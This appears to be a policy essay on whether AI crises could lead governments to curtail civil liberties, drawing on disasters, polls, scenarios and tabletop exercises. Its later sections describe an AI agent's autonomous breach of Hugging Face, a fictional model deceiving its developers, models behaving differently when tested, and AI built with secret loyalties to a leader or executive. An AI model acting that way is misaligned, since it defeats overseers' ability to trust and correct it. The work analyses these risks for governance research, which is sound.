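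None of these three democracies turned authoritarian after its accident, but three cases are not many, and Lebanon shows that an accident can lead a government to restrict civil liberties. In August 2020, a neglected store of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. The government declared a state of emergency that let the army ban gatherings and censor the press. It had no foreign enemy to blame. Officials had known about the chemicals for years, and angry crowds were demanding that they resign. A government whose own military AI system had failed might have the same motive to prevent protests.

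### Hoping that a crisis will help

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that an AI crisis could make international cooperation possible. They think binding agreement on advanced AI is close to impossible now because the United States and China put national advantage first, international bodies can't enforce anything, and governments can't agree on basic facts. Companies also outspend regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI law, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. A crisis would leave less time for decisions and weaken the people who normally block them. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and describe preparing for one as second best.

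They rely on three cases:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** is their main success. It destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset value, and central banks and finance ministries used extraordinary powers to stop the panic. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and agreed on stricter rules about how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in the rules.
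- **WannaCry** was a mixed case. In May 2017 this malicious program, which locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British hospitals cancelled appointments before a researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.
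- **Covid-19** is their failure. Official figures count more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of all excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments nevertheless argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and built little that would help against the next pandemic.

They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable and harms all the major powers alike, people already trust the experts in the field, and institutions for coordination already exist.

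Much of Wilkinson and colleagues' advice concerns the last condition. They recommend that governments draft treaties now, in parts that can be adapted to different crises, and agree on "red lines" that would trigger prepared measures. One precedent is an agreement on refrigerant gases, which existed in draft for years before countries adopted a version in 2016. They also want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to have formal duties in a crisis and teams of experts who can work across borders. They want diplomats to set up back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and developers to build in shutdown switches and share more information about failures. They also suggest that allied governments rehearse crises and investigate their causes jointly, and that poorer countries get help to prepare so that others don't impose rules on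 them.

At home, they want governments to have contingency powers ready, such as demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting an AI system. Pre-defined conditions would trigger these powers, and the crisis regime would be "subject to democratic accountability", with judicial limits and strict transparency. Those safeguards address several of the five questions that help to identify an authoritarian response. But the proposal sets no expiry date for the emergency regime as a whole, and someone would still have to decide whether a trigger condition had been met.

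The three cases support the advice to prepare better than they support the general claim. Wilkinson and colleagues write that all major economies suffered banking failures in 2008, but no Canadian bank failed, and China's economy grew by about 9% the following year. Covid-19 struck every major power and killed millions, so it came closer to equal harm than the financial crisis did, but cooperation still failed. WannaCry's supposed contribution to the rules of state behaviour in cyberspace is also doubtful, because a UN expert group had already worked out the norms in 2015. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also supports preparing, noting that the policies adopted in a crisis are often those that are ready and look easy. Security agencies usually have proposals ready for the powers they want, too.

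A more basic problem is that the paper measures success by how well governments coordinated rather than by how free their citizens remained. It cites the September 11 attacks as a crisis that changed international security cooperation and financial monitoring, without accounting for what happened to detainees. It also attributes the speed of the response in 2008 to emergency powers that bypassed "normal veto points", which include legislatures and courts.

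The American bank bailout, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider the best example of a fast response, shows why checks on emergency powers matter. The Treasury's first draft, in September 2008, asked for $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress added an oversight panel, a special inspector general and some judicial review. The House voted the revised bill down once, and shares fell sharply, but it became law about two weeks after the Treasury sent its draft. The delay did real harm, but it also gave Congress time to make an almost unlimited power subject to outside review.

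### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. It was an attack, but the spores probably came from one of the government's own laboratories, so the case also raises questions like those after an industrial accident, about who handled a dangerous material and who supervised them.

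At first, most people suspected foreigners. The first anthrax letters arrived soon after September 11, and their notes included the words "Death to America". In late October, ABC News reported that tests had found an additive that suggested the anthrax came from Iraq. The White House denied the report, which was wrong. By November the FBI thought the sender was probably a lone American, and scientists had identified the strain as one that American laboratories used in research.

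The US government acted before investigators knew who had sent the anthrax letters. Congress passed the Patriot Act while many of its offices were closed because of the letters, and the act included new limits on who could possess dangerous germs. Officials planned smallpox vaccinations in case a hostile state used the virus. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the letters at the United Nations while making the case against Iraq. The letters probably didn't cause the Patriot Act or the war, since September 11 is enough to explain both, but they made the threat from foreign biological weapons seem much less hypothetical.

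The FBI named its suspect, Bruce Ivins, only in August 2008. Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had killed himself about a week earlier. The FBI had spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth $5.8 million. The case against Ivins is not conclusive either, because a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. By then the United States had spent billions of dollars on biodefence, and many more people were working with dangerous germs. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the response had increased the number of people who could carry out a similar attack.

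An AI incident could be just as hard to trace. When Hugging Face reported its intruder to law enforcement in July 2026, it did not know whether the attacker had tricked a company's model into misbehaving or run one that anybody can download. The intruder had used stolen credentials, short-lived computing environments and public web services, none of which reveals an owner. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the event as apparently one of the first cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. He was right, but the agent's sophistication did not rule out a foreign military unit.

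The answer came within days because OpenAI's security team had noticed the activity on its own side and the company admitted responsibility. Delangue then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Another developer might not admit responsibility, and a person who runs a downloaded model may keep no records. Identifying the model could also make matters worse. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because commercial models had refused to process the attack data. An American company can use a Chinese model, so traces of one in an attack would be weak evidence against China, but a frightened legislature might not see it that way.

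Some emergency measures don't depend on knowing who was responsible, so a government can reasonably take them in the first hours. Hugging Face closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials before it had any idea who was responsible. Measures against people or countries do depend on knowing, and ideally would wait until investigators have an answer. In the anthrax case, that could have meant waiting seven years, which no government would do. A more realistic rule would be to give any measure based on suspicion an expiry date, and to require officials to present new evidence when they ask to renew it.

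### Whether AI belongs with these disasters

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2026 that past technological disasters are the wrong events to use for predicting how governments will respond to AI. Many people expect governments to ignore AI risk until a disaster kills a lot of people, because that is what happened with other hazards. Krueger argues that politicians could usually wait in those cases because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there may be no smaller disaster first. If leaders understand this, he expects them to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both at least professed to want disarmament.

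The nuclear example shows that governments can act on a danger they have never seen, but before the first explosion they acted by building the bomb. Plans for international control came in 1946, after Hiroshima, and failed. The Soviet Union tested its own weapon in 1949. Leaders who believe that AI is enormously powerful may likewise want to have it first. Personal danger to leaders doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Covid-19 put Britain's prime minister in intensive care in April 2020, and the international response was still poor. Krueger could fairly answer that nobody expected Covid-19 to kill everyone, and the argument depends on leaders believing that AI might.

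Krueger's objection is a strong reply to the claim that governments can't act without a disaster, but a weaker reason to dismiss the record of industrial accidents, because most AI incidents will not threaten everyone. If a faulty model cuts off a city's electricity for a day, an inquiry and some new rules are much more likely than anything resembling a war.

Krueger's reference class, the nuclear arms race, set a worse precedent for civil liberties than industrial accidents did. Industrial accidents mostly led to inspectors and disclosure laws, while the arms race led to the secrecy and one-person launch authority that Cremer and Kemp criticise. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist. A similar law for advanced AI would cover work that thousands of researchers now publish, and a government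 could pass it without any AI failure.

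## Surveys and experiments on public fear and civil liberties

A government can pass a secrecy or surveillance law more easily if voters accept it. Testing securitization theory would require measuring this acceptance, which surveys can do. Researchers ran large surveys of this kind after the September 11 attacks and during Covid-19. In 2026, pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI, but most were about what AI companies should do.

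### Fear and trust after September 11

The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,488 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, but nearly 55% were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers that limited constitutional protections. Opposition varied with the measure, from 92% for investigating non-violent protesters to 77% for searching suspects without a warrant and 53% for detaining suspects indefinitely. Majorities favoured a national identity card (54%) and thought teachers should have no right to criticise anti-terrorism policy in class (60%).

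Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. The survey measured concern about another attack on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very" concerned. Each step up was associated with about 4.7 percentage points less support for liberties across eight specific measures, after adjusting for political trust, ideology and other traits. The difference between the two ends of the scale is therefore about 14 points.

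The effect of fear depended on trust in government. People who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government took the civil-liberties side about 70% of the time, compared with a little under half the time for people who felt threatened and always trusted it. Among people with little trust, fear made hardly any difference. Frightened people seem to accept new powers mainly when they also expect the government to use them well.

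The interviewers also tested how firm these opinions were by giving each person an argument for the other side. Of those who wanted to detain suspected non-citizens for as long as it took, 42% moved towards civil liberties after hearing that innocent people could spend a very long time in jail without charge. Of those who opposed such detention, 43% moved towards security after hearing that it would prevent further crimes. Smaller groups, 17% and 23% respectively, moved the opposite way. If a single sentence in a telephone interview can shift opinions this much, the first official explanation of an AI incident could also have a large effect on public opinion.

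### Who changes under threat

*Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans’ Support for the War on Terror* (Hetherington and Suhay, 2011) found in two national surveys that highly authoritarian people, who value obedience and conformity, favoured restricting liberties and using force whether or not they felt threatened. Less authoritarian people favoured these policies much more when they perceived a threat.

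In an invented example, 30% of voters are authoritarian, and 75% of them support a harsh law whether or not there is a threat. Among the other 70% of voters, support is 35% in calm times and 55% under threat. A threat then raises total support from 47% to 61%, giving the law a majority even though support among authoritarians has not changed.

Part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, since people who already support every harsh policy can't support more. The surveys also can't show that fear came first, because someone who already wants tougher policing may describe the threat as greater to justify it.

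The kind of fear may matter too. *The Political Consequences of Perceived Threat and Felt Insecurity* (2007) uses telephone interviews with 1,549 American adults from October 2001 to March 2002. Most said they felt secure despite the attacks. Support for curtailing civil liberties rose among the minority who felt insecure and also expected more terrorism. Stevens and Banducci (2022) argue that the influence of people's worldviews depends on the type of threat, so an AI failure might not influence the views of the same people as a terrorist attack would.

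### Half a million answers during Covid-19

For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly online survey that ran in 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. A longer survey covered 13,352 people in seven countries in the spring of 2020. Respondents rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements such as that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms for the health of society during a crisis like the one then under way. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing.

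At the start of the pandemic, 77% of respondents were willing on average, ranging from 42% in Japan to about 61% in the United States and 83% in China.

Worried people differ from calm people in many ways, so Alsan and colleagues used two methods to isolate the effect of worry. In the first, they compared weeks and regions with more and fewer Covid-19 deaths, adjusting for lockdowns and other policies. An increase in worry of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) raised people's willingness to sacrifice their own rights by 10.5 percentage points, to relax privacy protections by 12.9 points, and to let the government control the media by 17.4 points.

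They also ran an experiment in six of the seven countries, leaving out China. A random half of the respondents saw an explanation of how an unchecked epidemic grows and overwhelms hospitals. They divided the change in willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by the change in worry, which gave an effect of 16 points per standard deviation of worry. For example, if the explanation had raised worry by 0.2 standard deviations and willingness by only 3.2 points, the estimate would still be 3.2 / 0.2 = 16.

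An effect of 10 to 16 points can overturn a narrow majority but not a large one. In Davis and Silver's survey, it would have produced majority support for indefinite detention but left investigating peaceful protesters very unpopular.

Respondents to the longer survey also stated how many lives, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die, a policy would have to save to be acceptable. Those who had not seen the explanation required an average of 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everyone's. So people did weigh the benefits, but greater worry lowered these thresholds by about 11 and 14 lives, respectively.

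Alsan and colleagues checked whether respondents' answers matched their behaviour. Respondents whom the experiment had made more worried were 22 percentage points more likely to ask for a link to a contact-tracing app, though they did not have to install it. In a separate study, people's answers correlated with whether they gave $1,000 of the researchers' money to groups that defend privacy or press freedom, and with whether they backed petitions against lockdowns.

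Politics had a smaller effect than worry. People whose own party was in power were 4 points more willing to give up rights, and people who mistrusted the media were 5 points less willing. But American Democrats were much more willing than Republicans in 2020, even though a Republican was president, so loyalty to the party in power can't fully explain the results. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed as worry increased.

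Social position mattered more. The poorest quarter of respondents were 14 points less willing than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. Black Americans were also more protective of civil liberties in Davis and Silver's survey. People who expect a new power to be used against them are probably harder to persuade.

### How quickly attitudes fade

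General willingness to give up rights can fall within months. In January 2002, 47% of Americans told Gallup that the government should do everything necessary to prevent terrorism, even at the cost of their basic civil liberties. The figure was 40% in June and 33% in September. Just after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, 53% of Americans with an opinion thought that the average person would have to give up some liberties to curb terrorism. In March 1996, 32% thought so, although a different pollster asked the question.

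Views about particular measures changed much less. beSpacific's *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism* describes how Davis and Silver's team questioned 679 of the original respondents again in early 2003. The share who took the civil-liberties side on at least five of the eight measures rose only from 61% in the first round to 65% in the third, held in 2004. The first interviews took place two months or more after September 11 and may have missed the peak of fear. Gallup also asked people to approve almost any measure, and answers to such a question probably depend more on the public mood at the time than opinions about identity cards do.

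During Covid-19, people's willingness to sacrifice rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation between late March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worry declined. But worry and willingness remained about as strongly related for the rest of the survey. If AI incidents came in waves, each wave could renew a willingness to sacrifice rights that had faded after the last.

### American opinion about AI in 2026

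Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten respondents also wanted AI kept under human control. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

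The Cato Institute cited a more dramatic figure that autumn, without naming its source. It wrote that 17% of Americans think it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and that another 46% consider this significantly or moderately likely. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll with matching numbers, which the research firm Public First conducted online from 13 to 15 September among 2,064 US adults. Cato reported the 17% accurately, but the 46% combines two answers that Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* quotes as "significant risk" (20%) and "moderate risk" (26%), neither of which mentions likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well call that a moderate risk, but would hardly call extinction moderately likely.

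A smaller problem is that Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, presumably undercounts the people who think AI could destroy humanity one day. Its figure of 63% leaves out the 15% who chose "a very small risk", according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. Only 7% saw no threat.

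People can hold such beliefs without acting on them politically. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI. The survey predates OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, and AI may have become a higher priority since then.

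### Why worry about AI doesn't show support for emergency rule

Most of the 2026 questions concern companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can want strict rules for AI laboratories in order to avoid an emergency.

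None of these questions is about whether the government should monitor computer users, ban protests or postpone an election after an AI incident. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to covering an emergency power. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. But people who want an off switch may still oppose surveillance.

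Even support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the question asked. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll about slowing AI development, and Common Dreams covers a Data for Progress poll about a bill Senator Sanders was proposing. All four polls in the table date from September 2026.

| Poll | Respondents | Position | Support |
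|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30%, with 47% for slowing down |
| Politico | 2,064 US adults | Pause development to reduce risks | 48%, with 31% for continuing |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults | Slowing down would be a good thing | 55%, with 13% saying a bad thing |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause until guardrails exist, and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds |

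Most respondents who were offered the option of slowing AI development preferred it to a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference. If question wording can move support for a pause from 30% to more than two-thirds, a single question about emergency powers would also be weak evidence of public opinion.

The public also knows little about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under half of American adults could correctly judge whether AI can deceive people, and fewer could judge whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly after a real loss of control.

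In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. This is one warning sign for civil liberties in the polls, because a government that wanted to monitor users could appeal to the more common fear.

Answers given in calm times are also a poor guide to people's attitudes in a crisis. Alsan and colleagues recall that early in 2020 many Western commentators thought Chinese-style lockdowns were undesirable and politically infeasible in liberal democracies. Within weeks, large majorities in most of the countries they surveyed said they would give up rights.

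Trust can change just as fast. In March 2001, about 30% of Americans trusted the federal government most of the time. The figure rose to about 65% after September 11, then fell to 49% by December and, according to the Independent Institute, to about 30% by late 2004. In 2026, Americans have little confidence in either party's handling of AI, and 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Davis and Silver's evidence suggests that this distrust should make Americans reluctant to give up their rights. But it might not last through the first weeks of a crisis, especially if the government could blame a foreign enemy. After an accident at an American company, voters who already thought the government had regulated too little might blame the government instead.

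## Scenario studies and crisis exercises about AI

AI failures have not yet caused a national emergency that researchers could study, and surveys about what voters might accept after an AI failure can't show what officials would do. Some researchers therefore write detailed scenarios of how a crisis could unfold, and others run exercises in which officials and experts play the people in charge.

### What a scenario can and can't show

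Analysts usually start by choosing a few important uncertain factors, such as whether one company or many control the most advanced AI. They combine the possible values of these factors to get contrasting scenarios. For each scenario, they then work out who would learn of the problem first, what that person could lawfully do, and how others would react.

Three yes-or-no axes give eight combinations, and each additional one doubles the number, so analysts often have to select. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office (GO-Science) published in June 2026, starts from six uncertainties. These would give at least 64 combinations, but the office developed only five into full scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations asked outside experts to comment on its AI scenarios, then revised them. Such reviews can remove contradictions from a scenario, but they don't measure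 how likely it is.

A coherent scenario can counter the claim that an outcome is impossible. It can also expose a practical gap, such as a shutdown order that no agency has the authority to issue. But adding detail makes a scenario more convincing even though it makes it less likely. If a scenario contains ten events, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. And if three out of eight scenarios end in dictatorship, that doesn't mean the chance of dictatorship is three in eight, because the analysts chose the scenarios for variety.

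The choice of cases can also hide an outcome completely. GO-Science left out any policy response by the British government so that officials could use its five scenarios to test policies. That is a sensible choice, but none of the scenarios can then include an authoritarian response by that government.

### Which AI crises governments are least ready for

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to select scenarios more systematically. They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios once used for American emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities the government should have. To avoid this, they first chose the axes along which scenarios could vary, then looked for a scenario to fit every combination. They covered four classes of threat: loss of control, power concentration, biological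 threats and cyber threats.

| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many actors have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? | Does a human approve the decisive action? |

A president who lawfully holds emergency powers and deliberately uses AI to watch the opposition would be a "yes" on all three power-concentration axes. If only the answer on intent changed to "no", the case would be close to the ratchet effect.

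The paper's appendix defines the axes and rating rules but does not narrate the scenarios, so it contains no account of an incident that leads to a power grab. It names only one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race". Treating loss of control and power concentration as separate classes makes it easy to overlook a crisis that starts as one and ends as the other. Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the full set of ratings that Mengesha and colleagues describe would cover 28.

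They listed 65 government capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability and scenario, the raters first answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rated how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would cause, each on a three-point scale. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and none more than twice.

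The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked one of them might fail. Mengesha and colleagues rightly say these results are tentative, since the team that built the scenarios also did the rating. But the order is plausible, because most countries already have health and cyber defence agencies, while few officials have the job of recapturing an AI system or stopping their own superiors from using one to take power.

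Coordination, such as getting institutions to act together, ranked highest under most of the rules a government might use to set priorities. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, containing a deployed model came top, in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4%. A government can therefore do much useful preparation without new coercive powers, but where coercion helps, it may be decisive.

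The raters also assumed a "good-faith government" that would know when to use a capability and agree to use it. That assumption is reasonable for an escaped virus, but in a power-concentration scenario the government may be the culprit, and the ability to switch off AI models could help it silence a rival who relies on them. The raters scored harm to third parties only from a capability's intended use. They could extend the method by asking what a leader who wanted to stay in office illegally would do with each capability.

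### How AI could help a leader take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, drop the assumption of good faith. Writing for the research group Forethought, they identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants might obey one leader, even when the leader's orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive, for example, could build systems that appear to follow the law but covertly serve the chief executive. Those systems could then pass the hidden loyalty on to the AI models they help to design.
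- **Exclusive access.** A few people might be the only ones able to use AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Robots trained to put the president's commands first would remove one of the oldest checks on power, which is people's ability to refuse an order. In 2024, for example, hesitation in South Korea's security forces helped to stop martial law.

Davidson and colleagues argue that scrutiny of AI deployment falls in a crisis, when it would matter most. War might lead armies to rush AI deployment. Pandemics, natural disasters and political instability might prompt heads of state to deploy it quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. This is a forecast, but the history of hurried emergency laws makes it believable.

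AI failures, which are not on that list, appear in the discussion of democratic backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a leader from inside the political system. Davidson and colleagues expect misuse and loss of control, along with job losses and international rivalry, to add to social turmoil, and they cite research linking turmoil to both backsliding and coups. AI would also make backsliding easier. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour could let them prosecute opponents for minor offences or monitor far more people.

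In one illustrative story, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security. With exclusive access to the AI, he wins elections by a landslide and spies on the population. His systems then carry out a devastating cyberattack that investigators attribute to a foreign power, which gives him a reason to invoke emergency powers, and he eventually dissolves the legislature. The leader causes the crisis himself, an extreme case of the incentive Rooney describes, in which emergency powers encourage leaders to invite crises. If a genuine AI failure occurred, such a leader would not have to risk staging an attack.

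The story depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the loyalty risks also depend on governments and armies using that AI widely. It is therefore a better guide to a crisis in a heavily automated state than to a crisis in a state where civil servants and soldiers still do most of the work.

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and no single person to control enough military AI to stage a coup. They also advise governments not to merge AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary. That exception could matter a lot after a loss of control over an AI system, because officials might sincerely favour a merger for safety. Merging the leading projects would end the race between them and leave fewer sites to guard, but it would also create the exclusive access to advanced AI that a coup requires.

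### Who gains authority after a scare

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, shows how such a transfer of authority could start. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find signs that their most advanced model is deceiving them. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments demand a pause.

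The White House worries about both the AI and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The committee hears the evidence against the model and the argument that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government merges the leading projects and outside researchers help make the AI safe. A small committee of officials and executives controls the resulting superintelligence and happens to use that power fairly well.

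In the October chapter, a committee of a handful of people makes a decision that affects the whole world. Congress can question its members but has no vote on it. By the usual tests the response is hardly authoritarian, because nobody declares an emergency, bans a protest or postpones an election.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has quite different outcomes. An AI model causes deaths in intensive care. Protests break out in several states and the company withdraws the model. The White House sends more federal staff to oversee AI companies, and Congress passes a long-debated bill that makes them hand over their most advanced models for security testing. It also authorises $1.5 billion for safety research. Apart from the extra staff, the response is mostly ordinary legislation, and it fits Kingdon's theory that a crisis helps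 proposals that are already waiting.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of what the group thinks should happen, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan relies on slowing research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo says that, unlike the endings of the 2027 story, the plan would spread power widely and keep decisions reversible. But a long delay would need enforcement, so the plan avoids rule by a small committee only if somebody supervises the enforcers.

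An AI scare leads to a secretive committee in one of the group's stories and to an act of Congress in another. Both stories are coherent, so they don't show which outcome is more likely. The outcomes may differ because the evidence is easier for outsiders to check in the second story. Hospital deaths are public, and coroners and relatives can investigate them without the company's permission, whereas a leaked memo about a model's intentions is open to dispute and only insiders can examine the model.

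### What officials did in exercises

Unlike a written scenario, an exercise includes decisions by participants that its designers don't control. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each lasting about two hours. Participants played the president's senior national security officials, and 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, investigators traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

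The participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants considered |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

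Participants in the exercise thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They favoured more aggressive and disruptive action because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow. If real officials behave similarly, civil liberties and peace could be most at risk in the days before anyone identifies the cause.

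In every run, some participants also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI. So a government frightened by an AI failure might distrust one model and hurry to deploy another. This helps to answer an objection to Davidson and colleagues, that such a government would use less AI.

In two of the four runs, participants discussed civil rights in connection with installing shutdown switches in many networked products. Some also suggested that civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others objected that vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed. The participants faced no voters or lawsuits, so these discussions are better evidence of which options come to mind than of what a government would order.

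*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident. The proposed capabilities included biological surveillance, monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. So even an accident led participants to consider some of the tools governments usually expand after an attack.

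*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Participants spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis at all, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had made a mistake, so a real government in that position would have a motive to blame the criminals and leave the model alone.

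The participants also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in which players had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an American laboratory. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, along with a hint that China might have developed AGI. The players, some of whom represented the CIA and the Chinese government, discussed the legal and ethical limits of a response. One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events.

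### Whether anyone tests for abuse

Writers on preparedness mostly try to fill that gap. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study by Akash Wasil and three colleagues, proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal unit for AI emergencies. Gruetzemacher (2026) covers both the immediate response after a system has escaped control (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and longer-term resilience.

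Somani and colleagues warn that detection depends largely on developers' own tests, with few independent checks, and that a model may behave differently during tests. They recommend that governments consider compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. These recommendations are mainly about safety, but both measures would also make it harder for officials to misrepresent an incident. They also suggest that governments track computing resources, which could help with detection too but would threaten civil liberties if it extended to everyone's computers.

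None of these exercises appears to have tested whether the people managing the response would abuse it. Smith and colleagues studied what information, capabilities and plans the participants wanted. Everyone in their exercise played an executive official, so there was no judge to strike down a measure or opposition leader to object to being targeted by it. The exercises can therefore show that officials feel unprepared, but not whether giving them more power would be safe.

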